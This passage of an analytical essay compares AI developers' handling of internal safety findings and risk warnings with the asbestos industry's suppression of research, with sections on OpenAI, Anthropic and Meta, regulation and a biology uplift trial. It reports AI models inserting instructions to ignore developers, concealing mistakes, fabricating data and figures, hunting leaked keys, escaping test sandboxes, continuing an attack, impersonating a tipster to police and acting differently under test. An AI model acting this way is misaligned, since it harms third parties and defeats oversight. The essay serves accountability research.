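In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. That would break California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

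OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said proxy tests and its internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

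Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI itself has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

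OpenAI's procedure is hard to defend. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, so OpenAI could have amended the unclear sentence. Instead, it explained how it read the sentence in the same document that relied on that reading. But it kept none of this secret. It published the risk rating, the lack of an autonomy finding and its reasoning, which allowed the Midas Project to object within days.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so one could be under way. If the state found that OpenAI had misread its own rule, that would show the company failed to follow its safety framework, but not that it withheld a test result.

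### Meta's research on its own users

The best-documented case of a technology company keeping a research result internal concerns social media, not AI models. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), gave journalists and regulators thousands of pages of internal documents. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that, for most of the other problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped them than thought it harmed them.

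More documents emerged in November 2025, in a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. The filing describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta then ended the study without publishing the result, having decided that negative press coverage of the company had influenced the participants. The filing also quotes staff who believed the effect was real, including one who compared staying silent about it to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta said that it stopped the study because the method was flawed and that the plaintiffs had chosen their quotations selectively.

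Meta's objection has some merit. People who quit Facebook know that they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to. Gardner's mouse experiment also lacked a proper comparison group, but he asked for money to repeat it, whereas the plaintiffs say Meta stopped the research. The internal messages are strong evidence of what some employees thought, but weaker evidence of why managers made the decision, because the plaintiffs selected them.

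In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable in separate cases about harm to young users, and Meta said it would appeal. The verdicts do not by themselves establish that Meta suppressed research.

### Bad news the companies published themselves

On 16 September 2026, twelve days after the wiki story broke, OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour by its models and a new procedure for disclosing such cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the reports. OpenAI found 27 cases in which an unreleased model, when summarising its own work, had inserted instructions to ignore its developers. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

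Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this. A company determined to hide everything unflattering would not have published it, and Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that no industry-wide standard required the company to do so. The disclosure was legally voluntary, but it is less impressive because it came after journalists had exposed a similar incident and members of Congress had demanded answers.

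Some of the incidents were also months old when OpenAI published them. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, about eleven months before publication. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed the October incident only later, which would mean the delay came from slow monitoring rather than slow publishing.

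Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, and OpenAI may issue an early notice about them but doesn't have to. The wiki incident and the Hugging Face breach, which led to the procedure, both involved third parties, so the short deadlines would probably not have applied to either. Staff who want a case published can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled, so the final decision stays with the company.

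According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet from inside a test, or about one in 47,000 runs, and announced them at the end of July. That rate applies only to the kind of test Anthropic searched.

In September Anthropic published a closer analysis of the same incidents. In one transcript, its researchers strengthened the signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 carried on with the attack anyway, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also stressed reassuring points, including that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. It released the transcript so that others could check its analysis, which nobody could do with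 Gardner's slides after they disappeared.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on some real websites during tests and internal use. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case, on 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the model posed as a person who might have information about the case.

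The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. But the police said that such cases involve grieving families, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days after the event.

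The complaint combines two different failures, poor monitoring and withholding information. Anthropic monitored its tests badly if it discovered the tip in early October and called the police at once, but it withheld the fact from the people affected if it had known since August. Public reporting does not establish when Anthropic first knew. The company notified the police before it published its report, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

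Anthropic's reply to Congress had also left a question unanswered. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) states that the August letter asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. The October report gave part of the answer about two months after the letter. Both companies also declined to release the logs the members wanted. Companies may have good reasons to keep raw logs private, since they can contain security details, but a count of incidents would have given away very little.

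### Models that only employees can see

In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises the article, which drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions. Some wanted to pause training, and some accused managers of putting competition ahead of safety. Others thought people could control even much stronger models. Amodei said that Anthropic would not speed up training and release until it was confident that its models were safe and under human control.

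More than twenty interviews are good evidence that the worry is real and fairly common, but poor evidence about the models, because an employee can be frightened by a trend without having seen any particular result. Both companies publicly discuss the one specific concern in the summary, that models recognise tests and behave differently in them. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, raised it under his own name in September.

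Some information about stronger internal models is also public. In August Anthropic disclosed that it was making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Outsiders therefore know that such models exist and roughly how good one of them was, but they cannot verify the rest of what Anthropic says about them.

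### Which cases resemble Saranac?

The four practices that Ezell and Bucknall describe fit these cases reasonably well, though several cases belong under more than one.

| Case | Main practice | Best evidence | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's economic research | Information generation | Four anonymous sources, a quoted memo and a named former employee | That OpenAI withheld any particular result |
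| OpenAI's wiki incident | Information visibility | OpenAI's admission and network records | When managers knew, and why they kept quiet |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Information visibility | OpenAI's withdrawal of the terms | That the terms hid a safety finding |
| Anthropic's false police tip | Information visibility | Accounts from Anthropic and the police | When Anthropic first knew |
| Meta's Project Mercury (social media) | Information visibility | Internal messages quoted by plaintiffs | Whether flaws in the method explain the decision to stop |
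| Fears about unreleased models | Information visibility | More than 20 interviews | That either company hid a dangerous result |
| The Hugging Face review | Perceived credibility | The limits on what the reviewers could examine | That OpenAI set the limits to hide something |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Information acknowledgment | OpenAI's published documents | Which reading of the framework is right |

Among the AI cases, the wiki incident is the most similar to Saranac. OpenAI had an unwelcome finding that outsiders lacked, a commercial reason to say nothing, and a respectable explanation for its silence. If its staff understood in June what the agents were doing, the incident meets the definition of suppression, because the company kept an existing finding from the public and from members of Congress who asked.

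The asbestos companies went further. Their contracts let them decide what the laboratory published, and at least one company president asked in writing for a specific paragraph to be deleted. No comparable document from OpenAI is public. OpenAI's silence also lasted eleven weeks rather than decades, partly because the agents had left their messages on a site whose edit history anyone could read, while Gardner's slides were in a private cabinet.

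If the plaintiffs have described it fairly, Project Mercury is an even closer parallel to the mouse experiments, although the product was a social network. The company's own researchers obtained a preliminary result that was bad for the product, and the company had reasonable doubts about the method. It kept the result private and did not run the better study that could have resolved those doubts.

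## Do AI companies spread doubt or alarm about their own products?

In 1935 a Johns-Manville lawyer wanted asbestosis to receive "the minimum of publicity". The heads of several leading AI companies, by contrast, have said publicly that their technology could lead to human extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that AI companies that kept quiet could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew about dangers and did not talk about them. It seems odd to compare AI developers who announce the danger with an industry that denied it.

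AI companies do differ from the asbestos industry, but less than it seems, because a company can warn about AI in general while reassuring people about the model it sells.

### What the companies say

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention to recursive self-improvement, a stage at which AI systems could design and train their successors with little human involvement. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Anthropic called this stage plausible but uncertain and warned of a "loss of control". OpenAI predicted it would happen by March 2028 and treated it as a goal.

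Employees have given warnings too. In July staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

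On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Turner & Newall, by contrast, assured a worried customer in 1968 that its white asbestos had not been similarly implicated in mesothelioma.

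Most of these warnings are about future models. Anthropic's judgements of its current models are much milder. For example, it reported "very low" alignment risk for Claude Sonnet 5. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". Some of the people most worried about AI think this is too optimistic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

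The asbestos industry also admitted some danger when it conceded the case against crocidolite to defend chrysotile. An AI developer that warned only about future models or careless rivals would be doing something similar. Anthropic has gone further by also publishing reports of incidents involving its own models.

### Why a company might frighten people

The simplest explanation is that the people giving the warnings believe them. Some were worried before they had a company to promote. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. But this is weaker evidence of what they think now. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think humanity would go extinct. He may have learned something reassuring,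 or he may have found it less convenient to sound alarmed as OpenAI grew.

Other people see the warnings as marketing. Gary Marcus, an academic who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, told AFP that talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", because OpenAI and Anthropic had both just taken the first steps towards selling shares to the public. A critic on Iowa PBS called such warnings "doom trolling" and said they make the technology seem more important.

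A warning about what an AI model can do could also advertise it, because the dangerous ability is often also the useful one. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, told CBS that a model able to help make a biological weapon can usually help make vaccines too. Warnings about asbestos could not help sell it in this way, because scarring people's lungs did not make it better insulation.

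If alarm were generally good for sales, though, more technology companies would spread it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. Meta and Amazon have at least as much to gain from AI as Anthropic does. Alarm may suit Anthropic better because, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* notes, the company has built its brand on safety.

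A third suspicion is that the companies want to influence regulation. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would sideline its competitors. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes the possibility that executives stress the risks so that regulators will see them as the only people able to solve the problem and rely on them for guidance. Amodei rejects the idea that he wants such power. He said in the *60 Minutes* interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions, and agreed that no one had elected him or Altman (Fortune, 2025).

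Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is a better criticism than the charge of fear-mongering because it doesn't depend on knowing Amodei's motives. But any company that adopts a practice because it thinks the practice is right will probably want others to adopt it too, so whether a rule is good has to be judged separately from who proposed it.

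### Distant dangers and present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, instead accuses AI companies of distracting people from present harms by talking about future ones. Its article *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts this with tobacco companies, which cast doubt on present harms.

His main evidence is what happened in Europe in 2023. Politicians were working on the EU's AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In March some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on the risk of extinction. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the statement's words and praising the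 voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

This order of events is consistent with a strategy of distraction, but also with von der Leyen finding the warnings convincing and having separate reasons for wanting a weaker law. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned it together. The final act also fits his argument poorly, because it includes safety duties for the most powerful models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. Talk of catastrophe therefore seems to have brought these companies new duties as well as sympathy.

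His broader point, that companies can be selective about which risks they discuss, has better support. The 2025 transparency index found that developers disclosed particularly little about how people use their models and the effects of that use. OpenAI has published a lot about misaligned models, while former staff complained that it was too cautious about economic research. However, Amodei told CBS that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That risk is near-term and unflattering, so a company trying to distract people from AI's effects on ordinary life would be unlikely to raise it.

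### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | The company accepts real costs, and its private views match its public ones | Altman and Amodei were worried before their companies existed | In June 2026 both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks |
| Marketing or a bid for influence | Warnings coincide with fundraising, and the company supports only rules that favour it | The June 2026 warnings came as both companies prepared to sell shares | Several larger technology companies play down the danger |
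| Selective candour | The company says far more about distant dangers than about present harms | Developers disclose little about the effects of their models' use | Amodei warns about jobs, and both companies have published recent incidents |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. An executive may believe a warning and also notice that it helps to raise money.

The most useful evidence is a sacrifice that a company would make only if it meant what it said. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot tell what it would have earned otherwise. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's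 share sale.

Conditional promises reveal less about a company's sincerity than unconditional actions do. In June Anthropic proposed a system for suspending the most advanced AI development worldwide, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. A cynical company could safely make that offer because the condition is nearly impossible to meet, but a sincere company would attach the same condition if it believed that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because the company did not wait for its rivals to do the same and the evaluators could embarrass it.

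Internal documents would be better evidence still. Asbestos executives were more worried in private than in public. If AI warnings are mainly marketing, internal documents should show AI executives less worried in private than in their speeches. If the companies are disclosing risks selectively, the documents should include worrying research on present harms that they never released. No collection of internal AI company documents comparable to the Sumner Simpson letters is public.

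Even a complete set of files would show only whether executives believed their warnings, and a warning they didn't believe could still be correct. When CBS asked Amodei about the charge of "safety theater," he replied that people can already verify some of what Anthropic says, while the rest will depend on the future.

### Asking for more evidence

Older industries often responded to bad news by calling for more research. According to Kayser-Bril, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings on smoking directly. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that similar demands could now delay rules on AI.

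The quotations that readers are asked to tell apart come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer writing against climate action in 1990, and a 2024 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress about a California AI bill. The three sound alike, but people who sincerely think the evidence is weak use the same words as people who are stalling. The tobacco testimony was unreasonable because the evidence on smoking was already strong by 1965.

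Their better argument is that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, so a government that waits for evidence will overlook certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A researcher can readily test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtle bias in how the model describes people is harder to detect. And a record without disasters can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

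The paper then distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, such as releasing a certain model, from process rules, which govern how it works, for example by making it register models, assess their risks or report incidents. The paper accepts that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 process rules and finds that in February 2025 the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States had one at the national level, a government AI safety institute.

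The asbestos record supports this argument. A rule in the 1940s requiring Quebec's mining companies to trace former workers and report their causes of death would have cost little and restricted nothing. It could have alerted the government to the lung cancer cases in Ivan Sabourin's file without anyone first having to decide whether chrysotile was dangerous.

### The case for waiting

The best opposing argument is that a rule based on a guess has drawbacks and may be hard to correct. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer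 systems. His firm invests in technology companies, but it is sensible to ask how much risk AI adds, because restricting a model protects nobody if it provides only information that a search engine would.

Amodei shares some of this concern. Lockwood quotes Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns that overly prescriptive laws could impose tests that waste time and don't improve safety.

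Asbestos also illustrates this danger. The tentative American dust limit of 1938 stayed in use for thirty years, during which an employer could cite it as proof that a dangerous workplace was safe. A premature threshold for AI could give the same false comfort, particularly when models change every few weeks.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that governments should have a high standard of evidence for risks if they pursue "highly committal policy". Casper and his colleagues say much the same about substantive rules, and Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and a registry. The two groups differ mainly over how burdensome process rules are. Casper and his colleagues consider the burden small, partly because the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They accept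 that the information could later lead to stricter rules, but only if lawmakers found it convincing.

They also found that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a Meta vice-president and founders of several AI firms, had company ties that it did not mention. A note later added to the article acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify those affiliations. This is a milder version of the problem with J. Corbett McDonald's papers on Quebec miners. The article's argument may be right, but readers needed to know about the company ties.

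Some 2024 claims about missing evidence are now out of date. Lofgren wrote in her letter that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and no model has done so. But agents have since escaped a test and attacked another company's computers.

### Lobbying on a California bill

Lofgren's letter was about SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

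OpenAI had warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI and then opposed a bill meant to reduce them. The warnings may still have been sincere. A company can believe in a danger and dislike a particular law, so its public alarm is a poor guide to how it will lobby. The asbestos manufacturers, too, could defeat OSHA's 1975 proposal by arguing about cost rather than the hazard.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, consists mostly of process rules. Anthropic's support for it is some evidence against the claim that the company only wants rules for others, although Anthropic already published most of what the law requires.

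### Who gives regulators evidence

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. A company with superior technical knowledge could use this process to overwhelm officials with information that favours it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether this was happening. They collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After removing very short comments, duplicates and other unsuitable files, they had 2,664 left. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited.

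Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, a trade association cited nearly seven, and a university or civil society group between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

The researchers found no reliable difference between types of organisation in how often they cited their own work, although they had also expected businesses to do so unusually often, as an earlier study had found in the food industry. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

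Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone. They also argue that the low citation counts conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, but this claim goes further than the data support. The business category covers every kind of company that commented, so the firms citing little may not be the ones demanding evidence. The study also doesn't distinguish a website link to a detailed technical report from one to an advertisement, and it doesn't measure whether the comments changed any rule.

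Public comments may also be the wrong place to look for industry influence. In 1984, the Asbestos Information Association privately lobbied the White House budget office to stop the American asbestos ban. Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

### Coordinating in public

The asbestos companies cooperated largely in secret on the Saranac research and through their trade associations, and many of the details took decades to emerge.

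The best-known coordination among AI executives happened in public. On the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said they agreed. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would otherwise require, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want the case to cover subscribers nationwide. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

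The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Several executives praised the same essay, but that is not obviously an agreement, and Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. He asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, which may help the plaintiffs' case.

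The coordination also differs in content. The asbestos companies agreed to control what outsiders could learn, whereas Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators more access. But a slowdown could serve the AI companies' interests, because the leaders might stay ahead more easily if everyone slowed down together. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says private agreements between profit-seeking companies should not control AI safety. His clients do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

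President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September. But by November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Government rules on the pace of development would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals.

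## Where else does the comparison with asbestos fail?

AI companies' public warnings are one difference from the asbestos case, and the technology itself creates others. Chrysotile from a Quebec mine in 1975 was the same mineral as chrysotile from 1900, so a study of men who had breathed it for decades also applied to men who had just started. A test result for an AI model applies only to that model. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends learning from chemical regulation, but concedes that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor change can alter a model's safety.

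This weakens alarming and reassuring findings equally. A company can fairly say that its new model may no longer do something dangerous that last year's model did, but then it cannot rely on last year's good results either.

A national ban would also protect a country less from AI than from asbestos. Sweden protected its workers by cutting its asbestos imports. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that computing technology crosses borders in a way that buildings and seat belts do not. A country that bans an AI model can still suffer when someone abroad uses it. The early asbestos bans are therefore a poor guide to what one government could achieve alone.

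### Counting the harm

Mesothelioma is so closely tied to asbestos that doctors could count the victims of asbestos by counting cases. Most harms from AI are more like lung cancer, which has common causes besides asbestos. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudster may never learn whether AI wrote the messages. People are therefore more likely to disagree honestly about the size of such harms than they were about mesothelioma, and manufactured doubt would be harder to recognise.

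Asbestos also had a unit of dose, fibres per cubic centimetre of air, and AI has nothing similar. But having a unit did not produce agreement about the risk. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that American agencies in the 1970s derived very different risk estimates from the same studies of asbestos and other substances, because they made different assumptions about low doses.

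The larger difference is that Merewether examined people who were already ill, while the worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific review, listed scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and violations of privacy among the harms with clear evidence behind them. The evidence was growing but unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. The evidence on hacking has become stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but a biological attack with AI's help is still only predicted.

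Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. That forecast is reliable because it rests on well-understood physics, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do. The asbestos comparison therefore fits best for the harms that people can already observe, which are also the harms developers disclose least about.

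### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

Researchers have directly tested part of the forecast that AI will help untrained people make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the models' safety filters were switched off.

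The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. They calculated that, at the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

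The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. It also counts against some of the alarm, since experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The models did well on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

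The result is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic's more worrying biology results for Mythos 5.1 do not contradict the trial, since they came from a much newer model and from planning and design tasks rather than laboratory work. But the trial does not show that Mythos 5.1 is safe. It also did not include trained scientists or test whether novices could obtain the materials and set up a laboratory themselves.

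The early result of the second Saranac mouse experiment went out of date as the mice grew older. Claude Opus 4's abilities would not change with time, but findings about such models go out of date because companies keep replacing the models with stronger ones.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI developers support, helped fund the trial. Its representative sat on the advisory board that authorised publication, which on paper resembles the power of the Saranac sponsors. But the board's stated job was to assess the ethical risks of publishing, and the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before they started, disclosed the arrangement, and explained at length why their result was weak.

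### Decades of latency, weeks between models

A British surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47, and in 2000 his family won £1.15 million for his death. Gee and Greenberg (2001), in a history of asbestos for the European Environment Agency, trace his illness to damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under a London hospital. He had worked at the hospital as a student and trainee between 1966 and 1973, and nobody observing the tunnels in 1970 could have seen the harm.

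Many AI failures are visible immediately. For example, OpenAI's agents left their posts on a public wiki, and a moderator noticed within weeks. A developer therefore has much less time when only it knows of a problem, which makes a cover-up lasting decades harder to imagine. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers far more easily than a government can remove asbestos from buildings. But early detection and easy withdrawal don't help much if the harm is a single catastrophe.

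When conditions change quickly, researchers can measure only the risk of conditions that no longer exist, and a company can always say that things have improved. The same problem arose with asbestos. At the New York conference of 1964, researchers presented a study of Doll's Rochdale workers to support the view that the hazard might have been "completely eliminated". Dust levels had fallen, but few people had worked under the new conditions for long enough to develop cancer. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

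AI has the same gap for the opposite reason. By the time careful outside research on people is published, the company will usually have replaced the product it describes. The laboratory trial's results were published nearly eight months after its first session. At the pace OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by June 2026, each would release about six to eight models in that time.

Some AI harms may also be slow. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of hiring software that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. Each decision looks unremarkable, and the damage appears only when someone examines many of them over time. Asbestos is a better guide to harms of this kind than to a sudden attack.

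### Who can run the study

Outsiders established much of the truth about asbestos without the manufacturers' permission. When Selikoff could not get company records, he used the union's. In London, Newhouse used one hospital's pathology records, which went back to 1917. According to Gee and Greenberg, she found 76 people with mesothelioma, more than half of whom had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. Only someone with records that went back far enough could have done this research, but the factory's owner could not prevent it.

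An unreleased AI model has no equivalent of the union rolls and hospital archives that let outsiders study asbestos. Outsiders can test the model only if the developer lets them, so the developer controls its own results and decides whether anyone else can produce competing ones. This problem is worse for AI than it was for asbestos, and the concern is greatest for models that a company uses internally for months or never releases.

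After release, AI is much easier to study than asbestos was. Anyone with a subscription can test a model and publish the result the same day, and thousands of people do. But some important tests still require the developer's help. For example, Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, which ordinary subscribers can't normally get.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Some findings about AI could help people hurt others, unlike Gardner's finding that chrysotile might cause tumours in mice. If a tester discovers how to make a model give instructions for a weapon, publishing the method would make it available to everyone who uses the model. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, accepts this as a reason to withhold details. It also accepts that some safety research could help other companies build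 more powerful models, and that future models might learn bad behaviour from published descriptions of it.

Another justification in the essay is that preliminary findings might cause a false alarm. Unlike the others, this one was available to the asbestos companies, and one of Gardner's sponsors used a version of it against the mouse experiments. An AI developer that gives this reason should be able to say what further test it is running and when it will report the result.

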